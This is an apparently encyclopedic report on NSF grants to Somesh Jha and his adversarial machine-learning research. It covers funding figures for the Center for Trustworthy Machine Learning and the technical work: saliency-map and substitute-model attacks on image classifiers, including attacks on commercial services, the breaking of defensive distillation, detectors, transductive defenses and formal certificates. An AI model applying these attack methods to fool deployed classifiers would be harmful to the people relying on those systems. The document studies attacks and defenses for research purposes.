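# National Science Foundation Funding for Somesh Jha's Adversarial Machine Learning Research at Wisconsin–Madison

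## The awards and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studies how attackers can fool machine-learning models and how to build models that resist these attacks. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded part of this work, mainly through the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a six-university project that began in October 2018 with about $10 million.

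Jha came to adversarial machine learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to prove that a system meets its requirements. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 under Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, which automates such proofs. He joined Wisconsin in 2000 and turned to software security. A short biography from IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, lists intrusion detection, security protocols and malicious code among his subjects. Jha's university homepage now lists adversarial machine learning and privacy as his active interests.

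NSF had supported Jha long before that turn. Neurotree, an academic genealogy site that also lists grants, shows nine NSF awards to him that began between 2005 and 2016, and none of their abstracts mention machine learning. The first is a CAREER award, NSF's grant for promising young faculty, for work on detecting malicious behavior in programs whose source code the user cannot see. Later awards funded work on matching network traffic against the signatures of known attacks, adding security checks to old software, and analyzing smartphone apps. Three of the smartphone grants, from 2011, 2012 and 2016, are also listed for Patrick McDaniel, then a professor at Penn State and later the center's director. The two had shared NSF grants for seven years when the center opened.

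### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but an image classifier, the kind of model that a self-driving car uses to read signs, may classify it as a speed limit sign. Snow on the sign might also confuse the classifier, but snow falls at random, while an attacker searches for the alteration that does the most damage. A model that copes well with random noise can therefore still fail badly under attack.

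Let *f* be the model, *x* the original input, *y* the right answer and *ε* a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. An adversarial example is any input *x′* within distance *ε* of *x* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The model is robust at *x* if no such *x′* exists. Robustness over a test set is the share of inputs at which the model is robust.

The changes an attacker can make depend on how one measures the distance. A limit on the change in each pixel allows a faint haze over the entire picture but not stickers, while a limit on the number of pixels changed does the reverse. A model can be robust under one measure and fragile under the other. Some researchers don't require the change to be slight. One paper that NSF files under a center award defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to induce worst-case behavior in machine learning models", which would cover a wholly artificial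 image as well as a doctored photograph.

### SaTC and the center

NSF funded the center through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), its program for research on security and privacy. NSF counted about 200 new research awards in the program's tenth year and more than 3,800 since it began. Frontier awards, the largest class of SaTC project, support work shared by several institutions for up to five years. The class was new when McDaniel's group applied. For the round that closed in late 2017, NSF replaced its "Large" competition with the Frontier one and gave applicants one week in October to submit. In the next round, NSF set Frontier project budgets at $5 million to $10 million.

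The center's grant was just under that ceiling; Penn State put it at $9.98 million over five years. NSF presented the center as the leading item in a $78.2 million SaTC portfolio of more than 225 new projects in 32 states. If that total includes the center's full five-year budget, the center received about an eighth of the money, and the other projects averaged about $300,000 each. McDaniel argued for acting in 2018 because he wanted the theory of robust learning worked out before machine learning spread through critical systems.

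McDaniel led the center from Penn State, and Jha headed the Wisconsin part. The other founding members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at the University of California, San Diego, David Evans at the University of Virginia, and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for the June 2022 meeting of SaTC grant-holders, lists Jacob Steinhardt for Berkeley instead of Song.

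NSF funded the center through a set of collaborative awards, linked grants that each pay one university for its part of a common project, rather than sending the whole sum to Penn State for McDaniel to distribute. Each grant has its own number and budget, but all carry the same title and abstract. For example, CPS-VO's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, an entry in an online archive for researchers on cyber-physical systems, describes the entire center, although the grant covered only Virginia's share from October 2018 to September 2023. Readers can therefore mistake one university's money for the center's, or count the same project several times.

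The shared abstract sets out three lines of research.

The first concerns attacks on trained models, which includes adversarial examples. The center's members wanted to measure robustness on a formal basis and to know the limits and costs of attacks. This is difficult partly because many published attacks produce inputs that could not exist. For instance, the fields in a record of network traffic must agree with one another, and an attack that changes only one field yields a record that no real network would carry. On their poster, McDaniel and colleagues reported that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke rules of this kind. Enforcing the rules on those invalid inputs restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, so a test that ignores the rules makes models in such domains look weaker than they are.

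The second line of research deals with attacks on training data. For example, a spammer who gets enough junk mail labeled as legitimate can get similar messages past a spam filter without tampering with the filter directly. The researchers aimed to measure how much of this corruption a model can withstand and to find training methods that tolerate it.

The third line of research covered model theft and the abuse of generative models, which can produce fake text, images and video. A thief can copy a model that a company offers online without access to the company's computers. He sends the model many inputs, records its answers, and trains his own model on the pairs.

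Jha's group worked on more than the first of these. The papers that NSF lists under Wisconsin's award include one on model theft and several on adversarial examples. The center also planned a conference, an online course and summer schools.

### Jha's three awards

Since 2018 Jha has held three NSF awards on machine learning or data privacy. Neurotree lists their titles, years and investigators but not their award numbers or amounts.

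| Award number | Dates | Amount | Subject | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804648 | 2018–2023 | Not found | Wisconsin's part of the center, "End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems" | SaTC, Frontier |
| 1836978 | 2018–2022 | Not found | "Formal Methods for Machine Learning System Design", with Xiaojin Zhu | Formal Methods in the Field (not SaTC) |
| Not listed | From 2020 | Not listed | "User-Centered Deployment of Differential Privacy" | SaTC, Medium |

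Two independent records confirm that the center award's number is 1804648. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which Jha co-wrote, acknowledges NSF grants "SaTC-Frontiers-1804648" and "CCF-FMitF-1836978". The second is the formal-methods award, since "FMitF" stands for Formal Methods in the Field. NSF's publication repository also holds the paper's abstract under 1804648. Neither record gives an amount.

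NSF also funded the formal-methods award, but through a different program and for a different purpose. Jha held it with Zhu, a machine-learning researcher at Wisconsin. They proposed to write a formal specification for a complete system, such as a car. A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematical logic so that a system can be checked against it. They planned to use it at every stage of building the system's learned component, from choosing training data to monitoring on the road. Adversarial examples are only indirectly relevant to this work, because a misread sign matters under such a specification only if it leads the car to do something unsafe, and many misreadings do not.

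The privacy award, part of SaTC, is for work on differential privacy, not adversarial examples. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published statistics will barely change if any one person's data is included or left out. The publisher achieves this by adding a measured amount of random noise. Jha and his partners at other universities set out to learn how ordinary people understand the guarantee and to write software that would help organizations adopt it.

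The work under the awards overlaps more than the table shows. NSF's list of papers under the center's award number includes a set of four online experiments on how to explain differential privacy to laypeople, which is almost word for word the first task of the privacy award. Researchers often acknowledge several grants in one paper, and a grant number on a paper does not show which work that grant paid for. Jha also has Defense Department funding for a project he leads, described in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams*.

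### Award 2343611

HigherGov's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems*, an entry in a database of government grants, lists a further NSF grant to Wisconsin, award 2343611, with the center's title and abstract. The award is worth $3,366,846 and began on 1 October 2022. NSF first set the end date at 30 September 2024 and later moved it to 30 September 2026. Jha had run the Wisconsin part of the center from the start, but the entry lists no investigator, so it does not establish that the award was his.

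It is more likely McDaniel's. He left Penn State for Wisconsin in August 2022, and the award starts less than two months later. When an investigator changes universities, NSF can close the old grant and issue the remaining funds to the new employer under a new number. HigherGov also lists the award under solicitation 17-576, which stopped accepting Frontier proposals in October 2017. A transferred grant would still be listed under that solicitation, but a new project could hardly have come from it five years later.

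The papers support the same conclusion. One that NSF lists under award 2343611 examines how image classifiers rely on texture. Its code comes from the account of Blaine Hoak, one of McDaniel's doctoral students. Another paper tests intrusion-detection rules on traffic from a "cloud telescope", a system that collects unsolicited internet traffic from cloud servers. McDaniel's group has published on such a system.

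None of this is proof. McDaniel lists the center grant only under Penn State and has no entry for 2343611, although he still describes himself as the center's director. Penn State's grant ran until 31 October 2023, according to the university's database entry for the project, *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, so the two awards overlapped by thirteen months. The overlap could reflect a slow handover or a start date that NSF set retroactively. The amounts are also hard to reconcile, even with the entry for Penn State's award 1805310 in Grantome, another grants database.

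| Source | What the figure covers | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State (announcement) | Whole center | $9.98 million | Five years |
| McDaniel | Whole center | $9,649,366 | Aug 2018 – Mar 2023 |
| McDaniel | Penn State's share | $2,044,550 | Aug 2018 – Mar 2023 |
| Grantome | Penn State's award, fiscal year 2018 | $2,954,421 | Oct 2018 – Sep 2023 |
| Penn State (project database) | Penn State's part | $4,971,520 | Oct 2018 – Oct 2023 |
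| HigherGov | Award 2343611, Wisconsin | $3,366,846 | Oct 2022 – Sep 2026 |

NSF often pays large grants in instalments, so Grantome's figure for 2018 may be a first payment and the larger figure in Penn State's database may be the eventual total. McDaniel's lower numbers are harder to explain. His list may contain errors, since it gives the same total, $1,386,518, for three separate NSF grants.

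The $4.97 million at Penn State and the $3.37 million at Wisconsin are probably not separate parts of the original budget, because that would leave about $1.6 million over five years for the other five partners, including Jha's group, which is implausibly little for a center of this design. Either the two figures count some of the same money, or NSF added funds after 2018. Adding all of award 2343611 to the original total would give about $13.3 million, well over NSF's ceiling for Frontier projects. The safest reading is that 2343611 is center money held at Wisconsin, probably under McDaniel. It should not be counted as Jha's funding or added to the $9.98 million.

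Jha's own share can't be calculated by subtraction, because the figure in Penn State's database differs from McDaniel's. If the five partners had split the rest equally, each would have received about $1.0 million by the database figure or about $1.5 million by McDaniel's. But there is no evidence that they did, and the estimate is good to an order of magnitude at most.

### The position in late 2026

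Award 2343611 was scheduled to end on 30 September 2026, the latest end date on record for any part of the center. It is uncertain whether the award closed then, because NSF had already extended it once and the HigherGov entry listing it as ongoing dates from 4 April 2025.

That date also limits what the entry can show about budget cuts. Later in April 2025, NSF began canceling large numbers of existing grants, singling out work on diversity and misinformation. The center's abstract touches on both subjects, with its summer school for underrepresented groups and its research on machine-generated fake content, so the award may have been at risk. That is not evidence that NSF cut it, and it is unclear whether the terminations of 2025 and 2026 affected the center or Jha's group. The original Wisconsin award and the formal-methods award were not at risk because both had reached their scheduled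 end dates by 2023.

SaTC continues in revised form under a successor solicitation, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace* (NSF 25-515). NSF calls the renamed program SaTC 2.0 for short. Researchers could submit proposals at any time of year under the preceding solicitation, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, but the new one has two target dates. NSF also created a "Seedling" designation for proposals and abolished "Transition to Practice", the label for projects that turn research results into working tools. Research proposals must now include set keywords, and NSF limits how many proposals one person may join as a principal or co-principal investigator. That limit could matter to researchers with several simultaneous collaborations, as Jha had in 2012, when three of his NSF awards began.

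## Research on attacks and defenses for adversarial examples

Jha's three best-known papers on adversarial examples appeared in 2015 and 2016, before the center opened. Two describe attacks, and the third proposes a defense that two researchers at Berkeley broke eight months later. While the center operated, Jha's group worked on detecting adversarial examples and on models that keep learning after deployment. It also designed attacks specifically for the defenses it tested.

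All of this work starts from the same problem. An attacker has an input *x* that a model *f* classifies correctly, and he wants the model to put it in a wrong class *t* of his choosing. He looks for the smallest change *δ* that does this:

minimize ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure it by the number of altered pixels (*L*₀), the largest change to any single pixel (*L*∞) or the straight-line distance between the two images (*L*₂). No formula solves the problem for a neural network, so attackers approximate the answer with gradients, which measure how quickly the network's output changes as each pixel changes. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's weights during training, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image. Computing the gradients directly requires the weights, so this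 is a white-box attack, made with full knowledge of the model.

### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Its first two authors, Nicolas Papernot and McDaniel, were then at Penn State, and Jha was the third author. The attack gives each pixel a saliency score, which estimates how much brightening that pixel would help the attacker.

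Let *a*ᵢ be the rate at which the output for the target class rises as pixel *i* brightens (∂*f*ₜ/∂*x*ᵢ), and let *b*ᵢ be the sum of the same rates for all the other classes. The score is

*S*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × |*b*ᵢ| if *a*ᵢ ≥ 0 and *b*ᵢ ≤ 0, and *S*ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

A pixel therefore scores well only if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the others. The following numbers are invented:

| Pixel | Effect on target class (*a*) | Effect on other classes (*b*) | Score |
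|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0 |

The attack would pick pixel A. Pixel C raises the target class fastest, but it also raises the competing classes, so the rule excludes it.

Few individual pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and his co-authors scored pixels in pairs, adding each pair's effects together before applying the rule. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the scores and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

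They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. They took 30,000 digits and tried to make an adversarial example for each of the nine wrong classes of each digit, 270,000 in total. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each example took less than a second to make. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

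The altered digits had visible specks, so the researchers also asked 349 people online to read digits. Participants correctly read 95.3% of the untouched digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. Nearly all of the successful attacks were below the 14.29% threshold.

The method does not find the smallest possible change, because it never reverses an earlier choice. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later built an *L*₀ attack that needed about 16 pixels on average to turn an MNIST digit into a randomly chosen wrong class. The two versions of the saliency-map attack they ran needed 45 and 56. The search over pairs also scales badly. For the larger color photographs in ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, and they could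 not run the attack.

### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Also in November 2015, nearly the same team proposed a defense based on distillation, a procedure originally used to shrink a network by training a small one to imitate a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept the network the same size and used distillation to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

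The method depends on a setting called the temperature, *T*. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns a raw score *z*ᵢ for each class into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At *T* = 1 this is the usual softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender first trains a network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities for each training image as new labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one" instead of "seven". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at the high temperature, and sets *T* back to 1 when using it. The researchers expected the soft labels to keep the second network from fitting the training images too closely, and so to smooth out the steep gradients that attackers exploit.

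At *T* = 100, the success rate of the saliency-map attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.37 percentage points. The success rates came from only 100 images per dataset and a single attack, which the team had designed for undefended networks.

On 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. That month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples still existed for distilled networks, but existing attacks failed to find them.

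During training, the softmax divides the raw scores by *T*, so the network learns to produce scores about *T* times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at *T* = 100. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these scores. Raw scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, but scores of 500 and 300 give a second probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradients also round to zero, so the attack cannot use them.

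Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency-map attack mainly by dividing the scores by *T* again before computing the gradients. After two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network.

In their longer paper, posted in August, Carlini and Wagner built a new attack for each of the three measures of distance. All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation had a small effect, raising the average *L*₂ change needed to reach a random wrong class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature had seemed to strengthen the defense, but they found almost no correlation between temperature and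 the size of the change needed. They also made examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and found that these fooled the distilled network too.

A follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. The episode is a standard argument for testing defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. The 0.45% figure correctly measured one attack's success rate but gave little evidence about whether adversarial examples existed.

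### Attacks through a substitute model

Many companies let customers send inputs to a model but keep its weights secret. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that this secrecy offers little protection. In their black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the labels the model returns.

As in model theft, the attacker trains a model, called the substitute, on the target's outputs. He begins with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit. After the first round of training, he creates new images by shifting each one a small step in the direction that most changes the substitute's output. These images help locate the boundaries between the target's classes. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after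 six rounds. Finally, he runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task.

The researchers tested the attack on three commercial services that trained models automatically from customers' data:

| Service | Errors on ordinary digits | Errors on adversarial examples |
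|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 5% | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 8% | 96.19% |
| Google | 8% | 88.94% |

The Amazon and Google results took only 800 queries each. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. For MetaMind, the researchers also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they wrote by hand on a laptop trackpad. That substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet the service misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

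The researchers attacked digit classifiers trained for the test, not products that anyone relied on. They uploaded MNIST to their own accounts and had each service train a classifier on it. They did not know how the services had built the models, so the test was still blind. The changes were large, at up to 30% of the full brightness range for each pixel, but the researchers judged that people could still read the digits.

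The paper also contains evidence against the team's own defense. The researchers trained a distilled network and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The attack failed when they applied it directly but succeeded when they made the adversarial examples on a substitute model, which had not been distilled and so had intact gradients. Papernot and colleagues called defenses of this type "gradient masking" because they hide the gradients without correcting the model's errors.

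Adversarial training was a more effective defense. The developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. When the researchers trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, only 1.31% of the substitute's examples of that size fooled it. Training against changes of 0.15 was much less effective, and up to 71.25% of examples with larger changes fooled the classifier.

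### Detecting anomalous inputs

A defender may also try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. In the center's second year, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), including Jha, proposed such a detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. The paper appeared at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a truck so that the network labels it a cat. In some layers the numbers may still resemble those of other trucks, and the detector looks for this mismatch. At each layer it finds the *k* stored images whose numbers are closest to the new input's and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares the counts with those that are normal for images labeled "cat", using the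 statistic

*D* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ log( *k*ᵢ / (*k* *π*ᵢ) )

where *k*ᵢ is the number of neighbors from class *i* and *π*ᵢ is the share that one would normally expect. *D* is zero when the counts match expectations exactly and grows as they depart from them.

The detector converts each *D* into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary input would deviate at least as much. It then combines the p-values from all layers into one. Fisher's method, one of the combination rules the researchers tested, assumes that the tests are independent, although tests on layers of the same network are not. They also described an alternative that allows for dependence. Finally, the detector repeats the calculation for every other class. An input is suspicious if it looks unusual for a cat and quite normal for another class.

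The detector doesn't need adversarial examples to train, which matters because a defender can't collect examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet. Raghuram and colleagues compared it with five earlier detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, and it did best in almost all cases. The main exception was their own adaptive attack on the house numbers, where another detector, "The Odds Are Odd", had higher average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks adversarial inputs above ordinary ones. The new detector still did better against that attack when the changes to the images were small and the defender could tolerate few false alarms.

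The detector's results were less impressive on inputs that are merely unfamiliar, such as a photograph of an object outside the network's classes. It outperformed two detectors that, like it, had not been trained on such inputs, but did worse than one that had.

Their adaptive attack was an improvement on the evaluation of distillation. Counting neighbors gives an attacker no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced the count with a smooth approximation that does. But they assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network and only part of the detector. The attacker might not know, for example, which layers the detector used or its threshold for raising an alarm. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would work against someone who knew all of it.

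### Transduction and refusal

In all the defenses described so far, the defender finishes training the model before the attacker alters the inputs. With transduction, the defender instead waits for a batch of test inputs, updates the model on them without knowing their labels, and then classifies them. The attacker must therefore commit to his alterations before the final model exists.

Several groups had reported large gains in robustness from transductive learning. Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Jha, argued in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) that these gains came mostly from weak tests. The paper appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations.

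Let Γ be the defender's updating procedure and *U′* the altered batch. The attacker wants the updated model Γ(*U′*) to make as many errors as possible on *U′*. This is difficult because every change to the batch also changes the model under attack. The update may also involve random choices that the defender makes after the attacker has chosen *U′*. Chen and colleagues found that the obvious approach of repeatedly attacking the current model and then updating it works poorly, because each batch fools the previous model but not the one that results from updating on that batch.

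Their solution, the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), looks for a single batch that fools a collection of models the defender might end up with after seeing similar batches. A batch that fools all of them will probably also fool the defender's actual model.

GMSA broke three earlier defenses. One of them, DENT, adjusts part of the network to make its answers on the test batch more confident. Its developers had reported that it raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for fixed models. Under GMSA, the gain was less than 3 points even when batches arrived in their natural order. An attacker who could collect many inputs and choose what order to send them in defeated DENT completely.

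One version of transduction did significantly improve robustness against every attack in the study. In that version, the defender repeated adversarial training on each new batch with fresh random choices. Adversarial training is slow, so having to repeat it for every batch is a drawback.

The group then added the option of refusing to answer. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2020 that, for certain problems, combining transduction with refusal gives guarantees that are otherwise impossible. GMSA broke their method in practice, along with two others. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), Palumbo, Guo and colleagues tried to make the combination work for real networks. They presented the result at ICML in 2024.

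Florian Tramèr had given good reason to doubt that refusal helps by itself. He showed that anyone with a strong detector could turn it into a strong classifier that never refuses, although running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computation. If nobody knows how to build such a classifier, claims to have built such a detector deserve suspicion, including claims about detectors like the one by Raghuram and colleagues.

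The reverse construction is more useful to a defender, and Palumbo and his co-authors applied it to transductive models. Suppose a model correctly labels everything within distance *ε*/2 of an image *x*. The defender has the model answer an input only if it gives the same label to everything within *ε*/2 of that input, and refuse otherwise. If an attacker moves *x* by up to *ε*, the point halfway between the original and altered images lies within *ε*/2 of both. The model labels that point correctly, so if it answers the altered image, it answers correctly. The option to refuse therefore doubles the distance over which the attacker can't cause a wrong answer. In practice, a defender can only approximate the check, by searching the neighborhood for a point with a different label.

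Palumbo and colleagues reported significantly better robust accuracy than earlier methods under both AutoAttack and GMSA. Testing with GMSA makes the result more credible than the earlier claims for transduction, though the same group developed both the defense and the strongest attack in the test. The scores are also not directly comparable with those of ordinary classifiers, because a model that may refuse to answer has an easier task.

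### Later progress

Adversarial examples remained an unsolved problem for image classifiers after these papers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported that adversarial training with more data and computing power produced a CIFAR-10 model with 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100% at the time. The researchers predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% with this approach, partly because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object, even to people. Models published since then may do better.

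Jha has also moved on to language models, where his work includes testing the safeguards that developers use to block harmful output.

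## Research on the formal analysis of machine-learning models

The saliency-map and substitute-model attacks count as successful whenever the model mislabels an input. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), Dreossi, Jha and Seshia argued that researchers should focus instead on errors that make the whole system violate its specification. Jha's NSF formal-methods award, which began the same year, is based on a similar idea.

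### Errors that matter to the whole system

Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera photographs the road, a neural network decides whether the picture shows an obstacle, and a controller brakes if it does. The specification requires the car to stay at least 2 meters from the obstacle. In signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, this reads:

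G[0, *T*] ( ‖*c* − *o*‖ ≥ 2 )

Here *c* and *o* are the positions of the car and the obstacle, and G[0, *T*] means "at every moment from 0 to *T*".

There are 256^1,800,000 possible color images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, too many to check the rule against each one. Dreossi and his co-authors narrowed the search with two analyses that ignore the pictures. One finds the situations in which the car obeys the rule if the network is always right, and the other does the same for a network that is always wrong.

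If the obstacle is a cow too far away for the car to reach, the car is safe even with the always-wrong network. If the cow steps out just in front of a fast car, the car breaks the rule even with the perfect network. The network's errors matter only between these extremes, where the car obeys the rule with the perfect network but breaks it with the always-wrong one, so this "region of uncertainty" is the part worth searching.

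A second program then looks for misclassified images within the region. It changes things that vary on real roads, such as brightness or the position of another car, rather than individual pixels. For each error it finds, the system-level analysis checks whether the error would make the car break the 2-meter rule. If not, the program updates the region and continues. In a test on Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, the search found both harmless and dangerous errors. In one misclassified image, the other car was too far away to matter. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough for a possible violation. Because the search worked by sampling, finding no errors would not prove that the car is safe.

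The researchers also tried to repair a network by retraining it. This borrows from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a model-checking method that Jha published with Clarke and three others in 2000. They trained a small network to detect cows, using 1,000 road images split into 800 for training and 200 for validation, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then trained the same design with a different penalty for errors, the hinge loss:

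loss = max(0, *k* + *w* − *r*)

where *r* is the network's confidence in the right label and *w* is its highest confidence in a wrong one. At *k* = 0, training penalizes every error. At *k* = −0.1, it ignores errors in which the wrong label leads by less than 0.1, and so concentrates on confident mistakes. The counterexamples in the table are images that the original network misclassified.

| *k* | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on counterexamples |
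|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The networks may well have been close to guessing, despite the apparently large gain on counterexamples, because an accuracy of 0.50 is what guessing gives on a balanced two-class set. When *k* is negative, a network that gives both labels a confidence of 0.5 incurs no penalty, so training would not improve it. The log loss, another measure of error, was between 0.68 and 0.70 for all three negative settings, and a network that always answers 50–50 scores 0.69. The set of counterexamples may also have been tiny, since a network with 95% accuracy misclassifies only about ten of 200 images. Dreossi and colleagues called the result very preliminary.

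In a separate experiment, the researchers added the counterexamples to the training images and put the retrained networks back in a driving simulator. The networks reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images. The car still hit the obstacle in the difficult positions, but at a lower speed because the networks detected it earlier.

### How much data robust learning needs

Retraining on altered inputs may also fail for lack of data. Jha studied this problem with Kamalika Chaudhuri, one of the center's founding members, and her student Robi Bhattacharjee. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), presented at ICML in 2021, they examined when learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one.

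Bhattacharjee and his co-authors studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or, when there are more than two features, a flat surface. Most earlier work dealt with classes that overlap, where the most robust classifier can differ from the most accurate one. They instead assumed that some classifier labels every example correctly even after an attacker moves the example by up to *r*.

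Let *n* be the number of training examples and *d* the number of features, such as pixels. The robust loss is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can make it get wrong with a move of at most *r*. Suppose that the classes are only just far enough apart, so that no linear classifier tolerates moves larger than *r*. For every learning algorithm, there is then some source of data of this kind on which

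expected robust loss ≥ *c* · *d*/*n*

while a standard algorithm that puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes achieves

expected ordinary loss ≤ *c′* · *ρ*²/*n*

Here *c* and *c′* are constants, and *ρ* is the width of the data divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If *ρ* stays fixed, doubling the number of features doubles the data needed for robustness in these hard cases but leaves the bound for ordinary accuracy unchanged.

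Any boundary between the classes is accurate, but only one is robust, because shifting it toward either class would bring it too close to that class. To find this boundary, the algorithm needs examples from the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with *d*.

The extra data is not needed when the classes are further apart. Suppose a margin of *γ* remains on each side of the boundary after the attacker has moved every example by up to *r*. For this case, the researchers gave a form of adversarial training whose expected robust loss is at most of order *Δ*²/(*γ*²*n*), where *Δ* is the width of the data. This bound does not depend on the number of features, *d*. Halving *γ* quadruples the data needed, and the bound becomes useless as *γ* approaches zero. The center's 2022 poster mistakenly gives 1/*n* in both cases, omitting the factor of *d* that separates them.

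These results do not cover neural networks. The favorable bound extends to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a transformation of the inputs, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues left extending the unfavorable bound to later work. The unfavorable bound describes the worst case for each algorithm, so a particular dataset may be easier.

### Lipschitz certificates

For a neural network, one can obtain a guarantee by limiting how fast its outputs change. Let *F*(*x*) be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest *L* for which

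‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x′*‖ for all inputs *x* and *x′*.

Let *m* be the margin at *x*, meaning the highest score minus the second highest. With straight-line distances, no change to *x* smaller than

*m* / (√2 · *L*)

can alter the label. The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the top score and raises the runner-up at the same time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the method, give the corresponding formula for other distances.

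For example, suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, so the margin is 2. If *L* = 4, no change smaller than 2/(1.41 × 4), or about 0.35, can alter the label. If an analyst can prove only that *L* is at most 40, the certificate is still valid but covers only changes smaller than about 0.035.

Once the bound on *L* is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network, and the certificate covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. But it guarantees only that the label is stable, so if the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it will make the same mistake on all similar images.

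A good bound on *L* is hard to find. The simplest method, multiplying the constants of the individual layers, usually gives far too high a figure because it assumes that each layer most strongly amplifies what the previous layer amplified most.

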